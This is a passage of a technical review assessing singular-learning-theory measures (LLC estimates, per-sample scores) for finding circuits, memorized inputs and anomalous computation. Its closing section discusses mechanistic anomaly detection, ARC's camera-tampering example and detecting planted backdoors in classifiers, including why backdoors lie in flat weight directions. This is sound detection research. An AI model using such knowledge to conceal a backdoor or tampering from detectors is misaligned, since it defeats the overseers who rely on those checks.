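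On natural text the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and among the attention heads it was $-0.18$. This test used only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. However, removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on this text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so at least part of the circuit was active. Reducing each component's output by just 1% gave a similar correlation of 0.19, so the severity of ablation does not explain the mismatch.

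The choice of data may not have isolated how the model chooses the right closing bracket. For 18 of the components, Ji and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates with a loss that compares only the probabilities of the four closing brackets. The median estimate fell to 68% of its original value on the generated strings, but to 0.06% on natural text. So on natural text, nearly all of the estimate came from other changes in the predictions, such as in the probability that a bracket comes next.

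The correlation with ablation also depended heavily on how the noise was scaled. It rose to 0.86 on the generated strings and 0.56 on natural text when the researchers added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of scaling it to the weights in each matrix. The exact LLC would be the same in either case, because smooth changes of coordinates don't affect it. They do affect the estimates, and singular learning theory doesn't specify which scaling to use.

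### Changes during training

If a measure can be used to tell when a mechanism forms in a component, it should change when that component's causal effect changes. Ji and colleagues tested this by comparing changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, after removing what they could predict from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation for three quantities. The second column compares changes in each component's quantity with changes in its own ablation effect, and the third compares them with changes in the median ablation effect of all the components.

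| Quantity | Own ablation effect | Median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions, at $n\beta/\gamma = 10^6$ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Each component's Fisher trace followed the median component's effect about as well as it followed its own component's effect. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared by the whole model, so a rise in one component's trace is weak evidence that the component has taken on a new role.

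The count of constrained directions is more specific to the component and closer to the theoretical meaning of the LLC. But its correlation of 0.40 came mostly from the 118 components outside the circuit, and the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. The count may still be working correctly as a measure of dimension, but someone using it to detect a circuit's growth would miss most of that growth.

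The last quantity in the table is the curvature of the loss when the component's whole output is multiplied by a factor close to 1. Its high correlation with ablation is unsurprising, because ablation multiplies the same output by zero. Accounting for this quantity left almost no association between the Fisher trace and ablation (0.07).

A component's Fisher trace can also change because other parts of the network change. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints, for example by taking a component's weights from one and the earlier layers from the other. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes in its trace, the earlier layers for 35% and the rest of the network for 44%. Late in training the traces rose, although changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered them.

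The eight heads in the first layer posed a further problem because they can compensate for one another when one is removed. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket, measured as the difference between the two brackets' logits, by 2.80. The effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of these separate effects (the correlation between changes was 0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

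### Does the LLC add anything to Fisher information?

In theory, the estimate depends on more than the curvature of the loss, since $w^4$ and $w^6$ have the same curvature at zero but different exponents. To test whether this matters in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared the estimate from the actual loss with the estimate from its quadratic approximation, using the same samples. At $n\beta/\gamma = 10{,}000$, the part beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the estimate, and below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. They project that this share would typically be about 0.2% at $n\beta/\gamma = 10^6$.

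The share grew as the samples spread out further, to 2.4% with disturbances of 20% of a typical weight and 9.5% at 40%. It was 44% for one MLP early in training, but those samples had left the safe region. The part beyond curvature didn't indicate what a component did, either. It had a slightly negative association with ablation effects and a positive one, 0.50, with the estimates from the SGLD chains that had ruined the model. Those chains did measure something other than curvature, but it was mainly how steeply the loss rises far from the trained weights, which was similar in every component.

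Pairs of components were a weak exception. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the network's response to another, and compared this with the part of the effect of ablating both that the separate ablations don't explain. After they controlled for Fisher information, the correlation for pairs in the circuit was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for other pairs.

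This undermines the claim that LLC estimates in a large model detect degeneracy that curvature misses, though it doesn't refute the theory, which concerns the limit of zero tolerance. As long as the samples preserve the model's predictions, one could calculate nearly the same numbers from the Fisher information. Cullen and colleagues observed that the LLC estimate and the trace of the Hessian diverge in small networks, but this doesn't establish the claim, because a count of directions can fall while the sum of their curvatures rises.

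Fisher information might be enough to recover the exponents if one measures how it changes near a minimum. A model that outputs $w^k$ when the correct output is zero has a loss proportional to $w^{2k}$, so its LLC is $1/(2k)$. Its Fisher information is proportional to $w^{2(k-1)}$. This is zero at $w = 0$ for every $k$ above 1, but the rate at which it vanishes as $w$ approaches 0 gives $k$ and therefore the LLC. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) builds on this relation to propose measuring degeneracy from the network's activations and Fisher information, as a complement to sampling.

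The results of Ji and colleagues come from one model and one artificial task, on which the model performs only moderately well. Another network might have more flat directions with fourth-order curvature. Their method also depends on their choice of safe region and of units for the weights. Still, a case for LLC sampling in large models now needs a direct comparison with Fisher information, which earlier studies at this scale did not include.

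### Compressing Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the LLC against how compressible a model is. They used Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Their main compression method was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They chose the range of values that raised the loss least, then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise within 0.5. A model that needs more values is harder to compress.

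As noted earlier, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates were harder to compress. Within each model, straight lines fitted this relationship with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints. Other tolerances gave similar curves. Urdshals and colleagues also tried other ways of compressing or damaging the models, with less consistent results:

- **Cruder quantization.** When the largest weight set the range of values, the number needed still rose with the LLC, but straight lines fitted less well.
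- **Factorization.** This replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with higher LLCs generally tolerated less of it, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the relationship flattened late in training.
- **Random noise.** With noise proportional to each weight, models with higher LLCs tolerated less. Noise of the same size for every weight gave no such simple pattern, perhaps because the weights themselves change in size during training.
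- **Pruning.** After the researchers removed attention heads at random and retrained the models briefly, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Training time is a serious confounder. In most of the models, the estimated LLC and the number of values needed both rise steadily during training. Plotting the number of values needed against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the LLC. Any quantity that rises steadily during training could show a similar link to that number. Comparing models with the same amount of training but different LLCs would be a better test.

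The theory also predicts much less than the straight lines might suggest. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that each weight needs about

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. For $\lambda = 300$, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, this comes to about 0.00000004 bits per weight, whereas rounding to just three values takes about 1.6 bits. Part of the reason is that the argument compares only the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the low-loss region. A cell can be smaller than the region and still stick out of it. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship and not the formula.

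The estimates were in the hundreds at $n\beta = 30$, which also suggests a problem with the sampling. An estimate of 100 means that the average loss rose by $100/30$, or about 3.3, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 28. These samples must have been well outside any region comparable to the safe region in Pythia-1B, and much further from the trained model than the compressed versions, whose loss rose by only 0.5. Some of the increase in the LLC during training could simply reflect the falling loss of the trained model. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates probably differ from the true LLCs and depend on the sampler's settings.

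Their study is still the more direct evidence about complexity, because compressibility is a practical measure of description length. Ji and colleagues tested whether estimates for components match causal importance, but a component can be causally important without being complex. Both studies average the loss over many inputs, so neither tests a score for individual inputs.

Per-sample LLCs would be especially vulnerable if the sampler left the safe region. If the sampled networks guessed almost uniformly, every input would have an average loss of about 10.8 and a score of about $n\beta(10.8 - \ell(x; w^*))$. The score would be highest for the inputs that the trained model predicts most confidently. A memorized licence text would therefore score high, but so would any other text that the model predicts easily.

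## Can the measures identify memorized inputs?

Researchers use the word "memorized" in two senses. In the counterfactual sense, which Feldman and Zhang made precise in 2020, a model has memorized an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data. Researchers measure this by retraining the model without the example and checking how much worse its prediction becomes. In the second sense, a language model has memorized a passage if it can recite it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) gives a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 32. The two definitions can disagree when the training data contains many copies of a text. For example, a model may recite a licence text perfectly even though retraining it without one of a thousand copies would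 barely change its predictions on that text.

Adam's case for using the per-sample LLC to find memorized inputs has three steps:

1. A memorized answer depends on weights that have very precise settings.
2. Small disturbances break whatever depends on precise settings.
3. So when SGLD disturbs the weights, the losses on memorized inputs rise most.

Even if all three hold, a high score identifies memorization only if few other inputs score as high.

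### Does memorizing require precise weights?

Adam illustrates the argument with a tiny network that has to give one input, $p$, a different answer from all the others. Adam's version has two hidden units, which actually produce a step and not a spike, but three are enough. If $R(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{s}\left[R(x-p+s) - 2R(x-p) + R(x-p-s)\right]$$

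is a triangular spike. It equals 1 at $p$ and falls to 0 at a distance $s$ on either side. Suppose we move the two outer corners apart, each by a small distance $\delta$. The output at $p$ changes by $\delta/s$, and inputs outside the spike still get 0. With $\delta = 0.01$, the error at $p$ is 1% if $s = 1$ and 10% if $s = 0.1$. A narrow spike therefore needs precise weights, and if no other input lies inside it, only the loss on $p$ keeps them in place.

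But the spike has to be narrow only if other inputs lie close to $p$. A 7 labeled "2" is close to ordinary 7s, so the network needs a narrow spike to fit it. A random string that resembles nothing else in the data could have a wide spike, and its memorized answer might then stay the same under a lot of noise.

Some evidence suggests that examples with wrong labels take up gradient directions that other examples don't use. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures roughly how many directions the gradients of individual examples together span in a network's last layer. Removing an example with a corrupted label usually reduces this number more than removing a clean one.

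### Whole networks that memorize or generalize

If memorizing needs more precision, a network that has only memorized its training data should have a higher LLC than one that has learned a rule.

The grokking experiments on modular addition by Cullen and colleagues fit this prediction. The LLC estimate fell as the networks began to get unseen sums right, even though it used only the training sums, on which accuracy barely changed.

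Their formulas do not clearly predict the fall, though. For the network with 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the memorizing solution gives an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100, well below the 80,900 mentioned earlier for the generalizing solution. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also allow for a generalizing solution that in effect uses fewer hidden units, but its LLC would be below 27,100 only if it used fewer than about 344 of the 1,024.

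Participants in a 2023 hackathon compared the two kinds of solution more directly. They trained networks of the same design on modular addition and on an operation with random answers, which a network can only memorize. The estimated LLC grew in proportion to the modulus for addition, but roughly with its square for the random operation. For small tables of random answers, it rose by about one per memorized example.

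This is good evidence for the first premise, but only when the networks being compared have the same architecture. In a footnote, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* describes a wide network that memorized points on a wave and a much smaller model that fitted the wave with sines and cosines. The memorizing network had the lower LLC because so many of its weights were redundant.

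Measures that take less compute than the LLC may also detect the change from memorizing to generalizing. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, one LLC estimate took 4,400 forward and backward passes. On one modular addition task, the difference in LLC before and after generalization was only marginally significant ($p \approx 0.05$). Measures based on the network's activations and Fisher information separated the two stages clearly ($p < 0.001$), and one needed only a single forward pass. On a second task, the LLC did separate the stages clearly.

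A high LLC for the whole network also doesn't identify which inputs it has memorized. In the network that learned random answers, every input needed its own weights, so all the per-sample LLCs should be about equally high. A memorized input can stand out only if the network uses shared computations for most other inputs.

### Which weights the sampler disturbs

The second premise depends on where SGLD moves the weights. When the pull toward the original weights is weak, SGLD moves them mainly along directions where the average loss is flat, so the premise holds only if a memorized answer depends on those directions. The loss on the memorized input may be steep there even though the average loss is flat.

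In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that in large models, the loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved, but in directions that differ from one example to the next. These directions therefore look flat when averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

To test this, they estimated the average curvature for some of the weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and removed the flattest directions from three layers. The model recited 99.9% of a set of memorized passages before the edit and 3.4% after it. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

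They ran the same kind of test on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The share of those images given their memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of these images correctly and had stored the memorized labels as exceptions.

These results support the idea that memorized answers rely on directions few other inputs use. They don't show that small disturbances can break memorized answers, because the edit removed whole directions. The edit also damaged more than the memorized passages, as the next table shows for the language model.

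| Behaviour | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes a different kind of fragility, to changes in the input rather than the weights. GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem dropped abruptly when about 2% of the poem was corrupted, but its performance on a recent news text declined gradually. A model could need nearly exact wording to reproduce a memorized passage and still store the passage in a way that is robust to changes in the weights.

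### Mislabelled digits

A direct test of the per-sample LLC used a two-layer classifier with 256 hidden units, trained with Adam on MNIST after 10% of the training digits were given wrong labels. The network learned almost all the wrong labels and still classified ordinary test digits nearly perfectly. As predicted, the mislabelled digits had clearly higher per-sample LLCs than the correctly labelled ones.

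Adam then fitted a simple linear model to the loss traces to separate mislabelled digits from normal ones. Its accuracy was above 0.95, and 96% of the digits it flagged were mislabelled. These numbers are hard to interpret because Adam doesn't give the share of tested digits that were mislabelled. If half were, an accuracy of 0.95 would mean that the model found about 94% of the mislabelled digits. If only a tenth were, it could have missed nearly half of them, because a model that classifies every digit as normal would be right 90% of the time.

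The mislabelled digits also formed their own cluster on a map of the traces. But Adam took the normal digits on that map from the test set, so the two groups differed both in whether their labels were correct and in whether the network had trained on them. Correctly labelled training digits would have been a better control.

On MNIST with its original labels, misshapen and ambiguous digits had the highest scores, and neat, typical digits had the lowest. The scores did not correlate with the losses before sampling. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the score just reflects how badly the network does on each digit.

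Adam and colleagues later repeated the test on a larger scale, using the variance of each input's loss as the measure. They gave wrong labels to 1,000 ImageNet images and trained Inception-v1. The variance averaged 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.958.

That is a strong result, but only about 1 in 1,270 labels in this dataset were wrong. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 500 of the mislabelled images would also flag about 9,000 normal ones. The pull was strong ($n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 4{,}000$), so the variance may mostly reflect the size of each image's gradient, but Adam and colleagues don't compare the two.

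### Planted phrases in a language model

To test this on a language model, Adam fine-tuned GPT-Neo on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Adam added several trigger phrases with unusual completions and trained until the model had memorized them. All the trigger phrases scored above 250, and all the normal examples scored below 220. The two groups' losses before sampling overlapped, so those losses could not have separated them.

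Adam also ran the normalized traces through an isolation forest, a standard algorithm that detects unusual data points without labels. The planted phrases got higher anomaly scores than the stories throughout sampling, and the gap was largest after about 100 steps.

This evidence comes from one model and a handful of phrases. Adam found the gap between 220 and 250 using the same examples it separates, and did not test a threshold on new ones. Adam also says per-sample gradients can catch these phrases, because the phrases look so unlike the stories.

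Another possibility is that SGLD undid some of the fine-tuning. GPT-Neo could already predict simple English before it was fine-tuned on TinyStories, but it had never been trained on the planted phrases. Pushing it back towards its earlier state would raise the loss on the phrases most, whether or not they depended on precise weights. One could check this by subtracting each example's loss under the fine-tuned model from its loss under the original model. If that difference separates the phrases from the other examples as well as SGLD does, sampling is unnecessary when the original model is available.

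### Cheaper ways to find memorized examples

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) approaches the same problem without singular learning theory. It measures how sharply an example's loss curves as the input changes, averaged over training. On MNIST with 10% wrong labels, the same proportion that Adam used but with a larger network, this measure detected the mislabelled examples with an AUC of 0.999. A simple score based on the network's lack of confidence reached 0.961, so mislabelled MNIST digits are easy to detect.

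Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up each example's losses over all of training. Networks tend to learn typical examples early and exceptions late, so exceptions end up with larger totals.

| Measure | What it requires | Detection of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample LLC | 1,000 sampling steps on the trained model | MNIST, 10% wrong: accuracy above 0.95, using traces |
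| Loss variance | 8 chains of 1,000 samples each | ImageNet, 0.08% wrong: AUC 0.958 |
| Input curvature | Extra gradients for every example during training | MNIST, 10% wrong: AUC 0.999 |
| Cumulative sample loss | Only the losses recorded during training | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong: 0.987 |

The rows use different data, so they can't be used to rank the measures. Results also vary a lot between studies that use the same data. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, input curvature scored 0.929 in Garg and colleagues' tests and 0.982 in Ravikumar and colleagues' tests.

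The amount of computation each measure needs is easier to compare. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues) adds up the gradients of the loss with respect to each input. It reports that this is about 140 times faster than computing input curvature and 10 times faster than computing cumulative sample loss, and that it also detects wrong labels very well. The loss variance test on ImageNet needed 8,000 evaluations of every image of interest, in addition to the sampling.

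The measures that need less compute track each example through training, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use them. When Garg and colleagues tried an older version of input curvature, which measures curvature in a single direction at the end of training, the cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 dropped from 0.82 to 0.17. The per-sample LLC requires only the finished model and some data to sample with, which is probably the best reason to use it.

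Detecting wrong labels is easier than measuring how strongly a network has memorized each example. Ravikumar and colleagues compared several measures with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. For cumulative sample loss, the correlation was 0.79 over all of CIFAR-100, but only 0.40 among the 5,000 most memorized images. For input curvature, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.16.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in image generators. The average input curvature of the training images rose as the model began to copy its training data, but an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model would copy it. A measure that separates groups well can therefore be of little use for identifying individual memorized inputs.

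Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give another reason to include simple baselines. On MNIST with wrong labels, they tested a different complexity score, calculated from how a classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers. They had predicted that it would do about as well as established scores. It did worse than those, and worse even than simple scores that use the same predictions and ignore the labels. Adam's experiments include no comparable test of the per-sample LLC against scores that take less compute.

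### Text with many copies

Text that a model memorized because it appeared many times is a difficult case. As we saw earlier, a computation scores lower when more of the data uses it. Suppose a passage depends on one weight of its own, with loss $b^2/2$, and makes up a fraction $h$ of the data. Its per-sample LLC is

$$\hat\lambda(x) = \frac{n\beta}{2(n\beta h + \gamma)}$$

The table gives the score for different numbers of copies in a million texts, with $n\beta = 10{,}000$. For comparison, the last row gives the score for an ordinary text that uses 100 weights, all shared with the other ordinary texts.

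| Text | Score at $\gamma = 1$ | Score at $\gamma = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Passage with 1 copy | 4,950 | 5.0 |
| Passage with 100 copies | 2,500 | 5.0 |
| Passage with 10,000 copies | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary text | 50 | 45 |

The model reproduces from memory both the passage with one copy and the passage with 10,000 copies. With a weak pull, the passage with one copy scores about 100 times as high as ordinary text, but the passage with 10,000 copies scores about the same as ordinary text. A stronger pull makes the number of copies matter much less, but even the passage with one copy then scores below ordinary text. It would stand out only if its loss were more than nine times as steep.

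The results of Merullo and colleagues do not confirm that repeated text is more robust. After their edit, the model still recited 16.1% of a set of famous quotations and 3.4% of passages from its training data, but it had to get only the last 8 tokens of a quotation right, compared with 48 tokens of a passage. If the model made errors independently at each token, these figures would mean that it got 80% of the tokens right in the quotations and 93% in the passages, so the quotations would be no more robust.

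A better test would compare texts with similar numbers of copies. *Don't Forget!* has a suitable control group for the Pythia models, made up of sequences that occur more than five times in the training data but that the final model can't recite. If recited sequences scored higher than these, the number of copies alone could not explain the difference.

### Rare inputs and general rules

A rare input can use a common computation. The sum 48,173 + 20,964 probably never appeared in a model's training data, but it scores low if the model computes it with the same weights it uses for many other sums. It scores high if arithmetic makes up only a small share of the data.

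The edit by Merullo and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model had memorized its arithmetic or calculated the answers with a precise method used for little else. A high per-sample LLC wouldn't distinguish between these explanations either.

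Memorized facts raise a similar problem, because the score would probably identify the rare ones and miss the common ones. The edit hardly affected some common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced performance on the names of companies' chief executives by 78%.

### Unusual examples with correct labels

Misshapen digits scored high on ordinary MNIST, and Garg and colleagues found high input curvature for ambiguous and unusual images as well as mislabelled ones. The unusual images are not necessarily false alarms, because a network may well have memorized them in the counterfactual sense. For example, it might have called a strange 4 a 9 if it hadn't trained on that image.

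Other unusual digits may score high only because they are close to the boundary between two answers. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a lead of $m$ over its only rival, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Adding the same small amount of noise to the lead raises the loss about 30 times as much when $m = 1$ as when $m = 5$, even if neither example needs any weights of its own. This can't be the main explanation for Adam's results, because the example with the smaller lead also has a much higher loss before the noise is added, and Adam found no correlation between score and loss. It could still explain some of the high scores. Removing the digit from the training data and training again could test this.

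### What a high score can be expected to catch

The per-sample LLC is best suited to one-off exceptions, where the network had to learn an answer that the computations it shares across inputs would get wrong. A mislabelled digit is the clearest example. Such inputs score high under a weak pull because few others use the same weights, and they can still score high under a strong pull because their own losses are steep. This may be why both the per-sample LLC and the loss variance detected wrong labels, at quite different settings.

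The score should be much less reliable for common facts, text with many copies, and isolated strings that the network can store loosely. It will also flag rare skills and some borderline examples. So it is closer to a measure of memorization in Feldman and Zhang's sense than a measure of whether a model can recite something. Feldman and Zhang have released their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but neither Adam nor the later study of ImageNet compares its scores with theirs.

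## Can the measures identify anomalous computation?

Memorization is one unusual process by which a model can produce an answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general problem of flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual process, even when the outputs look normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, proposed it in 2022. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so a detector has to distinguish them by how the model arrived at the prediction.

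Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. A mechanistic detector therefore starts from a trusted set of examples on which we assume the model works normally. It then flags new inputs that the model processes differently, without requiring anyone to understand how the model processes either the trusted examples or the new inputs.

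### Why researchers test on backdoors

A classifier with a planted backdoor might label ordinary photographs correctly but label any photograph containing the trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner, as an aeroplane. ARC recommends backdoors as a test because the model then has two clearly different ways of reaching the same answer, and the researchers know which inputs lead to each one. Researchers can also plant backdoors in very small models.

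The detector is given the input that contains the trigger and only has to recognise it. ARC expects this to be far easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all. This task is also more artificial than the distinctions ARC ultimately wants to draw, such as whether a character in a story answers a question wrongly because the model lacks the information to answer it or because the model represents the character as ignorant.

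### Correlation with trusted inputs

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) builds a detector from the loss covariances that Kreer and colleagues use to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The detector has no correct labels for new inputs, so it uses the model's own answer as the label. The loss on an input therefore rises whenever a change in the weights makes the model less likely to repeat its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The procedure has six steps.

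1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the trained model on the reference inputs and the test inputs, and keep its answers as labels.
3. Run SGLD from the trained weights, using the loss on the sampling set.
4. At each sampled weight setting, record the loss on every reference input and every test input.
5. Calculate the correlation between each test input's loss trace and each reference input's.
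6. Average these correlations for each test input, and flag the input if the average is low.

For image classifiers, they also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal picture of a ship only has to resemble other ships. The method doesn't need the original training data or any examples of anomalies.

### Why a backdoor should stand out

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to sit in directions that don't affect normal behaviour. A backdoor that used directions in which the loss on normal inputs is steep would damage the model's ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably reveal it. The gradients of backdoored inputs should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, and those of normal inputs mostly in steep ones. The correlation between two losses is roughly a weighted product of their gradients, which is zero if the gradients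 lie in separate sets of these directions.

They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights that classified shrunken MNIST digits. After normal training, they added a backdoor by training the network further to answer "0" whenever a faint noise pattern covered the image. It took 208 directions to contain 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient) for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. The change in the weights that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

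This supports the picture, but the difference in energy accounts for little of the detection. Assuming that every pair of gradients agrees in sign along every direction, Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed. In this network it was 1.15. Its square root is the ratio of a clean image's correlation with the trusted set to a backdoored image's, so under that assumption the clean image's correlation would be only about 7% higher. The real gap was probably wider, because the gradients of clean and trusted images agreed in sign more often than those of backdoored and trusted images. But the clean and trusted images all showed the digit 0, whereas the backdoored ones presumably showed other digits, so ordinary differences between digits may explain some of the disagreement in sign.

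The derivation also assumes the local posterior is Gaussian around a minimum with no exactly flat directions. Singular models violate this assumption, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer the argument only as geometric intuition.

The sampler's settings raise another doubt about how much detection depends on the flat directions. The experiments on image classifiers used $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, so the loss outweighs the pull toward the trained weights only in directions with curvature above 100. For language models the threshold was 5,000. In a sweep over settings on one classifier, detection was consistently good once $\gamma$ exceeded 1,000. As with the loss kernel, a pull this strong should bring the correlations close to cosines between gradients, at least where the gradients aren't tiny. The argument still holds, because perpendicular gradients have a cosine of zero,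 but a detector could then compute the cosines directly from one gradient per input, which none of the baselines does.

### Similarity and size

Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose correlation because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, and this extra variation can dominate the covariance. Correlation divides out how much each loss changes, which is the quantity that a complexity score such as the per-sample LLC is built on.

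The earlier two-weight network shows the difference. Suppose all the sampling data have loss $a^2/2$, and $n\beta$ is 100. The table gives the per-sample LLC of four test inputs and each input's correlation with a trusted input.

| Test input | Loss | Score at $\gamma = 1$ | Correlation | Score at $\gamma = 10{,}000$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $a^2/2$ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.0050 | 1 |
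| Normal but more sensitive | $5a^2$ | 5.0 | 1 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Backdoored | $b^2/2$ | 50 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| Partly backdoored | $a^2/2 + b^2/2$ | 50.5 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.70 |

With the strong pull, the backdoored input and the normal one have almost the same per-sample LLC, but correlation still separates them completely. The more sensitive input has the highest score, although it uses the same weight as the trusted data. With the weak pull, the backdoored input scores high, although its computation is no more intricate than the normal input's. Nothing in the sampling data depends on $b$, so only the pull keeps $b$ in place.

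Loss rises more, on average, for real backdoored inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that this is because backdoors are more fragile than the features used for natural images. Sampling on data without triggers could produce the same effect, at least in directions where the loss, and not just the pull toward the trained weights, limits how far the sampler moves.

To use some of this information, they also tried the concordance correlation coefficient:

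$$\mathrm{CCC} = r \cdot \frac{2st}{s^2 + t^2 + D^2}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two loss traces, $s$ and $t$ are their standard deviations, and $D$ is the difference between their means. If one loss always moves in the same direction as the other but three times as far, their ordinary correlation is 1 and their concordance is 0.6, or lower if their means differ.

### Backdoored image classifiers

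The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 pairings of an attack with a dataset, with triggered images making up 5% of the training data in each. They scored each defence with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which is calculated by adding 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracting the fall in accuracy on clean images, and halving the result. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 8% and loses 5 points of clean accuracy scores 0.925.

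The table compares the paper's detectors with seven existing defences. The best existing defence varies by row. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Best existing defence | Average correlation | Highest class correlation | Highest class concordance | Test inputs also compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
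| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

All the versions beat the best existing defence overall. The score of 0.928 comes from concordance, so it depends partly on the size of the changes in loss. Concordance did worse than the matching version with ordinary correlation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and better on the other two datasets. Its advantage was clearest for one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, where it reached 0.765 and neither version with ordinary correlation improved on doing nothing. Including the size of the changes therefore helps in some cases, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't report how well size alone detects backdoors.

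The highest score, 0.972, comes from using similarity without size. This version needs all the test inputs at once. It maps them together with the trusted inputs using UMAP, as Adam and colleagues did with the loss kernel, and rates each test input by its distance from the ten nearest trusted inputs. Backdoored inputs share a mechanism and tend to cluster, which makes them easier to separate. However, nearly half of the test images contained the trigger, and a detector looking for one anomaly among thousands of normal inputs would have no such cluster to use.

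The benchmark scores are hard to interpret, partly because Lyons Keenan and colleagues set the threshold for rejecting an image separately in each case to give the highest DER. They did the same for two of the existing defences, including STRIP, the best overall, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. The other five defences, which try to repair the model, ran with default settings. A detector with a threshold chosen this way can't score below 0.5, because the threshold can be set to reject nothing, but one of the repair methods scored as low as 0.020.

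Every attack also makes the network answer with the same class, 0. In a dataset with 100 classes, rejecting every image that the network puts in class 0 would stop the attack and reject only about 1% of the clean images. If the trigger normally works 97% of the time, the DER would be about 0.98. A defender wouldn't know which class to reject, but a score that was low for everything the network puts in class 0 would do equally well without distinguishing the backdoor from normal processing. On one CIFAR-10 model, a map of the correlations separated triggered images from clean ones within class 0, so the method probably does more than detect the class. Scoring only the images classified as 0 would test this properly.

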